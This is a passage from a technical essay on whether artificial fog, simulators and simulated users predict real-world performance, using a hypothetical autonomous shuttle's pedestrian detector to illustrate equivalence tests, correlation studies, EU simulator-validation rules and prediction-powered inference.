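With *b* = 9, *c* = 4 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 points. The artificial fog fails because this interval does not lie entirely between −2 and 2 points. Testers use a 90% interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% chance of error.

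The makers would need many more pairs to pass. Even if the true failure rates were equal and the results differed in 6.5% of scenes, as they do here, they would need about 1,400 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing. With a very large sample, the two tests can disagree in the opposite way, with a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to pass. If 3,200 of 100,000 actors were missed only in real fog and 3,000 only in artificial fog, the difference would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.01), but its interval of 0.1 to 0.3 points would be well within the margin.

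The margin should depend on the claim the makers want to support. If they want to claim that fog lowers the detection rate by at most three points, an error of two points is already large. They may also test only whether the artificial fog is too easy, since fog that is slightly too hard is much less dangerous.

Riccio and Tonella counted an automatic validator as matching human judgement if the difference was not significant and the odds ratio, a measure of the size of the difference, was below 1.43. This is better than relying on significance alone, but it still doesn't account for the uncertainty of a small sample. In four of their comparisons, a validator agreed with people on all 20 images. By the failure-free formula, that result is compatible with disagreement on up to 14% of new images.

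### Matching individual failures

In the same table, artificial fog does worse at revealing individual failures. Of the 17 actors the detector missed in real fog, it missed only eight in artificial fog (47%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 72%). An engineer using only artificial fog would have overlooked the other nine and investigated four failures that did not occur in real fog. Artificial fog is still informative, because only about one actor would appear in both sets of failures if the two were unrelated.

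Overall agreement hides this weakness. The two versions gave the same result in 187 of 200 scenes, or 93.5%, but artificial fog too thin to cause any misses would have given the same result as the real fog in 183 scenes, or 91.5%.

The makers should also run the detector on the original clear images. Suppose it misses the actor there too in five of the eight shared failures, perhaps because a lamp post partly hides the actor. Those five misses provide little evidence about the effect of fog. Excluding them, real fog accounts for 12 misses, and the artificial fog reproduced only three of those.

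Finally, they should photograph some scenes twice in real fog of the same density. Because fog drifts, a detector may find someone in one photograph and miss them in the next. If the detector repeated only nine of its 17 misses in the second set of real photographs, the eight it repeated in artificial fog would be nearly as good a result as real fog can achieve. If it repeated 16, the artificial fog would clearly be the problem.

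To test whether artificial fog ranks detectors correctly, the makers need results from more than one detector. They can run several on the same 200 pairs and compare the ranking in artificial fog with the ranking in real fog. To compare false alarms, they also need a similar set of pairs without pedestrians.

### Matching severity and calibrating the generator

A paired test is fair only if the real and processed images show equally severe weather. Assion and colleagues set the levels of their artificial weather by eye, which does not give a visibility in metres. The shuttle's makers could check their fog by placing a black-and-white board 40 m from the camera. With 150 m of visibility, the fog formula predicts that the board keeps 45% of its contrast, measured in light intensity. If it keeps only 35% in the real photograph, either the visibility sensor is wrong or the fog is uneven, and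 the makers should find out which before they process any images. They should match the visibility of each pair separately, because their list counts both 60 m and 190 m of visibility as dense fog, and these affect a distant pedestrian very differently.

Adjusting the artificial fog until the detector's failure rates match those in real fog can hide a fault in the processing. For example, if real fog also left droplets on the lens, making the artificial fog too thick could produce the right failure rate, but the match might disappear with a cleaner lens or a different detector. Comparing several severities makes such a fault easier to detect, because artificial fog that matches at 150 m only because one error offsets another will usually be wrong at 75 m and 300 m.

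Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, give a more general account of what it means for one synthetic image to match reality. They start from a description *s* of a scene, such as the positions of the cars and the weather. A synthetic image *x* has output-value fidelity for a network *f* if

$$\exists\,\tilde{x} \in R(s):\; D\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

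*R*(*s*) is the set of all real images that fit the description, *D* measures the difference between two outputs, and ε is the permitted difference. At least one real image in the set must produce nearly the same output as the synthetic image. Input-value fidelity compares the pixels, and latent-feature fidelity compares the network's internal features. Safety-aware fidelity requires only that the network reach the same result about objects that matter for safety. For example, the two images still match if the network detects a car only in the real one, as long as the car is too far away to be a danger.

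Cheng and colleagues prove that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network's output is stable under every change as large as the difference between the images. This is often untrue, so a photorealistic image can still be a poor test. The definition is also easy to satisfy when the description is vague. For "a pedestrian in fog", some real image will almost always produce the same result as the synthetic one. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by using pairs of images of the same scene.

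They selected 90 real images from the driving dataset KITTI and made three synthetic versions of each. They then ran three object detectors on the pairs and counted inconsistent predictions, meaning large objects that a detector found in one version but not in the other. Size served as a crude substitute for a safety analysis. To calibrate the generators, they tried contrast, brightness and sharpness settings from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, or 125 combinations. These are the results for images in the style of the CARLA simulator:

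| Detector | Inconsistent predictions, best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 123 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 244 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 130 |

The best setting differed for each detector and produced 12% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. The choice of generator could matter much more. For FCOS, images generated from a depth map had at least 230 inconsistencies under every setting. Cheng and colleagues measured the improvement on the same 90 pairs that they used to choose the settings, so it may be smaller on new scenes. They plan to separate these two steps in later work. The shuttle's makers could use 100 of their pairs to adjust the artificial fog and the other 100 to test it. They should repeat the test whenever they replace the detector.

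### Simulators in vehicle approval

Under the EU's rules for approving automated vehicles, a simulator's validity also depends on its purpose. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence to describe the objective of the test and justify the permitted difference between simulation and reality for that objective. The manufacturer must also list the scenarios in which it compared the two, along with their limits. Possible measures for this comparison include the detection rate, the positions of vehicles over time and the moment when braking starts.

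The manufacturer must also look for errors in the program and estimate the numerical error in its calculations. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the results most. For the shuttle, the manufacturer could change the simulated visibility by 10% and measure how much the number of missed pedestrians changes. If the number doubles, the manufacturer needs an accurate visibility sensor. Finally, the manufacturer estimates how all the uncertainties together affect the results and adds safety margins where necessary. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

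The regulation leaves the accuracy threshold to the manufacturer's analysis, which is sensible because no single threshold would suit both braking distances and pedestrian detection. But a lenient threshold could let a poor simulator pass, so the reliability of the validation depends heavily on how critically the authority reviews the justification. The regulation also allows manufacturers to validate the environment, sensor and vehicle models separately. Separate checks of a fog model and a camera model could miss an error that arises only when the simulator combines them. Manufacturers must also use enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios, which no finite set can guarantee.

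Similar requirements now apply more widely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving as adopted in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the new rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

### When no real data exist

All of these comparisons need real data, and for some conditions none exist. Nobody should film a child running in front of the shuttle on an unlit road in heavy rain, so the makers can't compare a simulation of this scene with real footage. Some developers interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had a similar problem. One of them tested generative-AI products for safety but had no user data to show how varied the tests should be. Another team judged generated data by the generator's own confidence, treating scores above 90% as a sign of high quality. The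 team member who described this recognised that it was circular, since a generator can assign high confidence to inaccurate data about a condition missing from its training data.

The makers' reasoning would be circular if they trained the detector on simulated rain, tested it on images from the same simulator, and took the good score as evidence that the simulation was realistic. Using a second simulator helps a little, because if the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The EU regulation suggests such comparisons as a way to estimate uncertainty. But the simulators may agree because both use the same formula for rain.

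It is more useful to collect real data as close as possible to the missing condition. The makers can compare simulated and real images of an adult in heavy rain by day, and of an adult on an unlit road in dry weather. Good matches would support the simulator, but they would not test effects that need both rain and darkness, such as raindrops shining in the headlights. Filming a child-sized dummy on a closed track on a rainy night would test those effects, if the detector responds to the dummy as it would to a child.

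If they can't do even that, simulated failures can still give them a reason to investigate, or to keep the shuttle off unlit roads in heavy rain. But they can't estimate the failure rate on real roads from simulated successes, because they don't know how closely the simulation matches reality.

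## How well processed data have predicted real performance

A paired test compares one detector's results in real and artificial fog, but most published comparisons cover many models. Researchers score each model on processed data and on real data, then measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. They usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Published values run from about zero to almost 0.9, largely because the researchers compared different things.

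### The disagreement of 2020

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to image processing carries over to new, unaltered photographs.

They first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, because models that do better on the standard test usually do better on new images too. They therefore fitted a curve β to 78 standard models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

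$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is accuracy on the new images. If standard models with an acc₁ of 80% usually have an acc₂ of 68%, a model with the same acc₁ but an acc₂ of 71% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Taori and colleagues then took the models that differed from the standard ones in training or design, and correlated their robustness to image corruptions with their effective robustness on four sets of real images:

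| Real images | Difference from the standard test | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single frames from videos | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from a second video collection | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to disturbances added by processing is at most a weak guide to robustness on real data, but their results for video frames show a stronger link. This may be because videos often contain motion blur and compression damage, although they leave the cause open. Some training on corruptions also helped on one of the video sets, YTBB-Robust, where a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Such gains did not appear consistently on the other sets.

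The ImageNetV2 result is less relevant to weather. The photographs in ImageNetV2 contain no particular disturbance, so there is little reason to expect a model that withstands artificial fog to do unusually well on them. The models also differed little in effective robustness. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and one of the clearest exceptions among the more accurate models exceeded its predicted accuracy by only 2.1 points. With so little variation, even a good predictor of effective robustness may have a low correlation with it.

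In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an earlier version of this work by comparing processed and real disturbances that matched more closely. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry". They then compared ten classifiers' errors on these photographs with their average errors on the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. The classifiers ranked very similarly on both, and the published error rates give a rank correlation of 0.94.

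The size of the improvement matched much less closely. The best training method reduced the error rate from 65% to 45% on artificial blur, but only from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur. A tester with only the artificial images would have expected almost three times the real gain. Some of the ranking is also uncertain, because four of the ten models had error rates between 54.2% and 54.8% on the real photographs, a difference of six images.

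Hendrycks and colleagues also tested training methods on real changes that look nothing like blur. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, embroidery and so on. Another dataset contains shopfronts from Google Street View, which the classifier has to sort into 20 types of business. They trained the shopfront classifiers on images from the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on images from France. These are the results for ResNet-50 with different training methods (the first column is the corruption error relative to AlexNet, the others are ordinary error rates, and lower is better throughout):

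| Training | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-R | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Added speckle noise | 68.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
| Textures of paintings | 69.3% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a neural network whose internal values have been deliberately altered. It gave the best score in the first three columns, but made the shopfront classifier worse in France. It also raised errors on North American shopfronts from 27.2% to 30.5%, so the change of country does not fully explain the French result. Only AugMix improved on ordinary training in all four columns, and it reduced errors in France by just 1.3 percentage points.

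The kind of change explains much of the disagreement. Blur, noise and compression alter the fine texture of an image, and so does painting an object instead of photographing it. Training against artificial changes in texture helped with all of them. French shops have different architecture and signs, which noise and blur don't imitate. In a similar test on clothing photographs, where the size, viewpoint and visibility of the clothes changed, AugMix raised the average score from 55.1% to 57.3%. But it raised the score under normal conditions even more, from 77.6% to 80.4%, so the classifier improved overall but did not become more robust.

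The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Hendrycks and colleagues call the results for blur and ImageNet-R a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but they also found that no method helped consistently with every change. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix scored 11.2 points higher than standard accuracy predicted. For the shuttle, these results give some support to using artificial blur to compare detectors for a vibrating camera, but none to using it to predict how the shuttle will perform in a town with different streets.

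### Segmentation in real and artificial weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They scored networks trained on Cityscapes on the Cityscapes validation images with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C applied, and on ACDC, a Swiss collection of images taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They list 26 combinations of network designs for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and tested some of them in two versions.

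They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The table gives their correlations and adds 95% intervals, which assume 26 independent models. It also adds a last column, which estimates how often, for two models chosen at random, the one with the better processed score would also have the better real score. This estimate uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which holds if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

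| Processed images | Real images | *r* | 95% interval | Same order in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The mean over all corruptions is useful for choosing between networks, but artificial fog is barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, at predicting which network does better in real fog. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the models are not independent. Six of the 26 are different sizes of one design, SegFormer, and five are sizes of another, InternImage.

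Visual resemblance was a poor guide to which artificial disturbances would predict real performance. The artificial snow looks very different from real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. ImageNet-C's frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the artificial fog did. The artificial fog hides a nearby car as much as a distant one, which may be why it predicted so poorly. The brightness corruption was an odd stand-in for night because it makes images lighter.

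Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each network's worst score over the 15 corruptions and found that it correlated slightly better with ACDC scores than the mean did. The agreement also held for two other measures of accuracy. They conclude from these results that researchers no longer need to capture images of changed conditions. This goes much too far, given their own figures for fog and night. Elsewhere they limit the claim to relative comparisons, which is easier to defend.

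*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark with 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, repeats the comparison with ACDC and reaches the same conclusion. It adds little independent evidence because it uses the same datasets and corruptions as the earlier study, to which it refers for the details. Of the 76 segmentation models, only those trained on Cityscapes are included in the comparison with real weather. The benchmark does not check the detectors' results against real disturbances, which would have been more relevant to the shuttle.

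### What a correlation across models can hide

Some networks are better than others, and this alone could produce a correlation between scores in artificial and real snow. For example, InternImage may outperform U-Net in artificial snow, real snow and sunshine. Clear images might then predict the networks' ranking in real snow just as well as images with artificial snow.

A partial correlation removes the part that a third score can explain. If *p* is a network's score on processed images, *a* its score on ACDC and *c* its score on clear images, the correlation that remains is

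$$r_{pa\cdot c} = \frac{r_{pa} - r_{pc}\,r_{ac}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pc}^2)(1-r_{ac}^2)}}$$

Agnihotri and colleagues do not give the correlations of clear-image performance with performance on corrupted images and in real conditions. If both were 0.85, controlling for clear-image performance would reduce their figure of 0.759 to 0.13, and testing on corrupted images would add almost no information. If both were 0.6, the figure would fall only to 0.62. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between performance on clear and corrupted images, so the models' general quality probably explains some of the result. General quality can't easily explain all of it, because it should then have raised the correlations for fog and brightness as well.

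This is also why the 2020 and 2025 results can both be right. Taori and colleagues (2020) removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before calculating their correlations, and Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) did not. A developer needs to remove it to find out whether a new training method has made a network more robust, but may not need to when simply choosing the best network for bad weather.

The wide range of models also inflates the correlation. Developers usually compare a few recent designs of similar quality, and rarely have to choose between a network from 2015 and one from 2023. If the models' scores on processed data were only half as spread out, with the same scatter around the fitted line, the correlation would drop from 0.76 to about 0.50. A published correlation is therefore likely to be too optimistic for the shuttle's makers, who may be comparing five versions of one detector.

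As with Synscapes, data that rank models correctly can still give the wrong failure rates. In the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, the error rate under artificial blur was about six percentage points higher than under real blur for an ordinary ResNet-50 but about seven points lower for the best model, so no single correction would have fixed both.

The makers could fit a line to the scores of models tested in both real and artificial fog, then use it to predict a new model's score in real fog. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical error would still be about 65% as large as if they had ignored the artificial-fog score and guessed the average. They would also need test data from real fog to fit the line, and a detector trained on the artificial fog might score far from the line.

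Agreement between two kinds of processed data is even weaker evidence of real performance. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, detectors' average scores on ImageNet-C's corruptions correlated strongly with their scores on the depth-aware corruptions of Kar and colleagues. Yet the detectors failed almost completely on some of the depth-aware corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur, while keeping reasonable scores on most of the others. Two artificial tests can therefore rank models similarly but lead to different conclusions about whether any of them is fit for use, and neither ranking shows how the models would perform in real fog.

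### Stereo depth by assumption

Some researchers have applied the segmentation result to tasks where nobody has checked it. In disparity estimation, a network calculates how far each point shifts between images from two side-by-side cameras. Nearby objects shift more, so a vehicle can use the shift to measure distance. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *DISPBENCH*, tested four such networks on artificial corruptions. They had no stereo images of real bad weather with known distances, because these are expensive to collect. They cited the correlation for segmentation as evidence that the corruptions could stand in for real disturbances. In an appendix they call this "a safe assumption", although that sentence is about optical flow, which tracks movement between video frames.

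The assumption may not hold, because a segmentation network can often recognise a road from its colour and position even in a poor image, whereas a stereo network has to match small details between two images. A raindrop on the left lens, for example, has no counterpart on the right. Artificial noise raised the stereo networks' average error from less than ten pixels to as much as 100, so they may be sensitive to different things from segmentation networks.

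*DISPBENCH* also compares corruptions on synthetic scenes with the same corruptions on real street images from KITTI, and finds that the average errors do not correspond. It concludes that simulators such as CARLA cannot be used to predict real performance. But only two network designs were available for both datasets, and the synthetic scenes show flying everyday objects instead of streets. The conclusion also assumes that corrupted KITTI images are equivalent to real bad weather, which is itself in question. The mismatch is a good reason to check a simulator's predictions, but it does not show that every simulator is unsuitable.

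### Simulated robots and lidar

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian and colleagues tested nine robot navigation programs in a laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a scan of it. They sent a real robot and a simulated one to the same targets. With the settings from a 2019 competition, success rates in the simulator and the laboratory had a correlation of only 0.18.

The main cause was the way the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot got stuck. When Kadian and colleagues adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. With only nine programs, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and the result comes from one laboratory. Still, the experiment shows that a single unrealistic rule can ruin a ranking, especially if the programs were trained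 in the same simulator and could learn to exploit the rule.

More recent work has made such comparisons for robot arms. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, published in 2024, reports strong correlations between simulated and real success, with the simulator's images and arm movements adjusted to match the real setup. In late 2025, Google DeepMind used Veo, a model that generates video, instead of a hand-built simulator. Its researchers checked the predictions for eight versions of a robot-control model against more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks, and reported that Veo could predict which versions would do better. Both studies mainly provide evidence about how models perform relative to each other.

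For lidar, researchers have more often tested whether artificial weather helps in training. In 2021, Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to lidar recordings from clear weather and found that detectors trained on them did better in real fog. As with A-BDD, this result makes the simulated fog more credible but does not validate it for testing.

### Simulated and human users

The same question applies to language models that play customers. In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test for assistants that use software tools. They compared the results with those from conversations in which a language model played the customer.

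The assistant's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, so a developer could seem to improve an assistant just by switching to a different simulated user. Compared with real people, the simulated users made the assistant look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These errors can partly cancel in an average, so a correct overall rate would not show that the simulation is realistic. The simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. They also exposed different failures from those that human users met.

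*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed frustration, and assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A developer can still use simulated users to find errors cheaply, such as changing the wrong booking. But if an assistant succeeds with 80% of simulated customers, its success rate with real customers may be lower, and the developer needs to test it with people to measure the difference.

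### Findings by purpose

The image comparisons provide no direct evidence on whether processed data predict individual failures, because their real and processed images show different scenes. The best available figures come from the matched images that Cheng and colleagues used to calibrate generators, and from the comparison of simulated and human customers.

| Purpose | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
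|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Agnihotri and colleagues: *r* = 0.759 for the mean of 15 corruptions and 0.867 for snow. Hendrycks and colleagues: nearly the same order of ten models on real and artificial blur. Kadian and colleagues: *r* = 0.844 after adjusting the simulator | Only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night. Taori and colleagues: −0.01 for ObjectNet after allowing for ordinary accuracy. Kadian and colleagues: 0.18 before the adjustment |
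| Estimating a failure rate | A line fitted to real results can correct a consistent error, but needs real data | Artificial blur was six points too hard for one model and seven too easy for another. Assistants' success varied by up to nine points with the choice of simulated user |
| Finding individual failures | Simulated cases can reveal errors that engineers then confirm | Cheng and colleagues: at least 105 inconsistent detections in 90 pairs of CARLA-style and real images. Simulated customers exposed different failures from human ones |

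## Combining real and processed results into a limited claim

Artificial fog that gives the wrong miss rate can still make an estimate more precise, as long as the shuttle's makers have some real results to correct it. In the 200 scenes they photographed in both real and artificial fog, the detector missed 8.5% of the actors in real fog and 6.0% in artificial fog. If they added artificial fog to 10,000 more clear images from the same population of scenes, and the detector again missed 6.0%, treating these images as real would give a miss rate of 6.0%, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. That narrow margin ignores the evidence from the pairs that the artificial fog may be too easy.

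### Correcting processed results with real pairs

Scientists have the same problem when they have a few careful measurements and a great many predictions from a machine-learning model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by averaging all the predictions and then adding the average error they observe where they have both. For the shuttle, the result in artificial fog acts as a prediction of the result in real fog:

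$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the detector missed the actor in real fog in pair *i* and 0 if it found them, and *f*ᵢ is the same for artificial fog. The *f̃*ⱼ are the results for the *N* = 10,000 further artificial scenes. The first term is the miss rate in those scenes, 6.0%. In the *n* = 200 pairs, the detector missed 17 actors in real fog and 12 in artificial fog, so the second term is 5/200, or 2.5 points, and the estimate is 8.5%.

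This estimate has no systematic error, even if the artificial fog is poor, as long as the pairs and the further scenes are random samples from the same population and the fog's makers did not use those pairs to adjust it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

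where σ² is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. Here σ² is 0.064 for the differences and 0.056 for the artificial results, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. The 200 real photographs alone would give 3.9.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the processed results a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f)$$

The bars denote averages. With λ = 0 the makers would use only the real photographs, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The margin is smallest when λ equals the covariance of *Y* and *f* divided by (1 + *n*/*N*)σ²<sub>f</sub>, which is 0.61 in this case.

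| Data used | Estimated miss rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 artificial scenes, treated as real | 6.0% | 0.5 |
| 200 real scenes | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 8.5% | 3.5 |
| Both, λ = 0.61 | 8.5% | 3.3 |

The weight does not change the estimate here because the detector missed 6.0% in both sets of artificial scenes. If it had missed 7.0% of the 10,000, the 200 pairs would seem slightly easier than average, and the weighted estimate would rise to 9.1%.

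With real photographs alone, the makers would need about 275 to get a margin of 3.3 points. Adding the 10,000 artificial scenes therefore narrows the margin as much as adding about 75 real photographs would.

### How agreement limits the gain

Engineers who run simulations know this technique as control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to driving tests, where they can replay a recorded drive in a simulator and so obtain a real and a simulated result for the same situation. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

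$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and processed results for the same case. This is not the correlation across models from the previous section. Artificial fog could rank 26 detectors perfectly and still have a low ρ for each of them if it hid the wrong people.

In the shuttle's pairs, ρ is 0.53 and ρ² is 0.28. When processed cases far outnumber real ones, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb for planning studies given in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), which says that processed data reduce the number of real cases needed by about ρ², or 28% here. A million artificial scenes would be worth only 77 extra real ones, compared with 75 for the first 10,000. The paper shows that, for yes-or-no results like these, no other unbiased method using the same results can do better in large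 samples.

The makers can use the formula to decide whether the pairs are worth collecting. For a margin of two points, they would need about 750 real photographs alone, or about 550 pairs plus the 10,000 artificial scenes. But each pair also requires a clear photograph with the same actor on the same spot, so collecting pairs may take fewer foggy days but more days overall.

When the real and artificial results agree less closely, the unweighted formula (λ = 1) can widen the margin. Suppose the detector still missed 17 actors in real fog and 12 in artificial fog, but only three actors in both. The margin would grow to 4.7 points, wider than with the real scenes alone. The best weight would reduce it to 3.8 points, and the 10,000 artificial scenes would then narrow the margin only as much as four or five more real ones.

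The makers have to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, so they can get it wrong. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when this does more harm than good. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighting helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 pairs but 0.24 for 20. The paper also found that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the makers can choose the weight on one half of the pairs and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. The correlation then has to be somewhat higher, about 0.10 for 200 pairs and 0.35 for 20.

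These formulas are also unreliable when failures are very rare. If the detector missed nobody in either version of the 200 scenes, the estimated variance of the differences would be zero, and the margin would come almost entirely from the artificial scenes. But 200 real tests without a failure show only that the miss rate is below about 1.5%.

The makers may be able to raise the correlation ρ by doing as Luo and colleagues do, who train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the situation. For the shuttle, these features could be the distance to the actor and the contrast of their clothing. Pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate, so if the makers set aside 50 of their 200 pairs for training, ρ would have to rise from 0.53 to about 0.68 before they gained anything.

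### Robot trials with a simulator

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the correction on a robot arm. They trained one control program to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each real object and repeated the trial in a simulator. They drew 60 of the real objects at a time and added up to 700 further simulated objects. Their intervals are wider than those from the formulas above because they remain valid for small samples.

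For this program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have required more of them, so the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a second program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. Both reductions are well below ρ² (about 52% and 35%), probably in part because the method gives the simulations full weight.

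Badithela and colleagues then left out the hardest of the second program's four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped. The simulator had correctly predicted that one position was harder than the others, but it could not predict which objects the robot would drop from the easier ones. The shuttle makers' results could have the same problem if much of their correlation came from distance. Tests with artificial fog may correctly predict that the detector will miss more people at 40 m than at 10 m without predicting which people at 40 m it will miss.

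The experiment also shows how hard it is to draw both samples from the same population. The 120 real objects came from the laboratory, but the additional simulated ones came from an online collection, after the researchers had removed objects unlike the real ones. If the remaining objects were still easier or harder to grasp, the guarantee would not strictly hold. The shuttle's makers would have the same problem if they photographed actors for the pairs and took the 10,000 additional images from ordinary summer traffic. If the pedestrians in traffic were mostly close to the camera, the detector might miss only 3% of them in artificial fog. Adding the correction of 2.5 points would give 5.5%, which might not be the true miss rate for either group.

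### Conditions without real pairs

The correction is calculated only from the pairs, so a condition with no real pairs can't be corrected. The makers can't apply the 2.5-point correction from fog to simulated images of a child in heavy rain on an unlit road, because the fog formula's errors are largely unrelated to those of simulated rain.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) replaces real data for a new task with the differences between real and synthetic results on past tasks. The method requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning there is no reason to expect a larger or smaller difference on the new task than on the others. Suppose the makers had measured how much results in artificial fog differed from results in real fog on 19 streets. If a 20th street is exchangeable with them, there is a one-in-20 chance that its difference is the largest. The makers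 could then avoid filming real fog on every street in town. The method would not help with the child in the rain, because they have no collection of similar tasks to compare it with.

### Thresholds and the worst condition

Once the makers have an estimate and a margin, they have to decide whether the detector is good enough. ISO's draft standard requires them to set the largest acceptable performance drop in advance, justify it, and judge each part of the operating domain against its own threshold. If they set no threshold at the start of the project, they have to set one during development, based on the model's ordinary performance.

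Under the draft, a model counts as robust in the tested respect if the measured drop is below the limit. This is too lenient for small tests. Suppose the limit is three points, the true drop is four, and the makers test only 50 pairs. The detector then has about a 40% chance of passing, assuming it never misses a person only in normal conditions. The makers should instead require the upper end of a confidence interval for the drop to be below the limit, which would make small tests harder to pass.

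Suppose the evaluators allow the detector's miss rate to rise by at most three percentage points under each of five disturbances. For each disturbance, they photograph 1,000 people both under that disturbance and in dry, clear daylight, and the pairs are independent. They leave out dense fog because earlier results already rule it out. Even at the low end of the interval, the detector misses 5.2% of people in dense fog, compared with 1.4% in dry daylight.

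| Disturbance | Missed only under the disturbance | Missed only in dry daylight | Drop (points) | Upper limit, one test | Upper limit, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk or dawn, dry | 14 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Night with street lighting, dry | 27 | 8 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Light or moderate rain by day | 16 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
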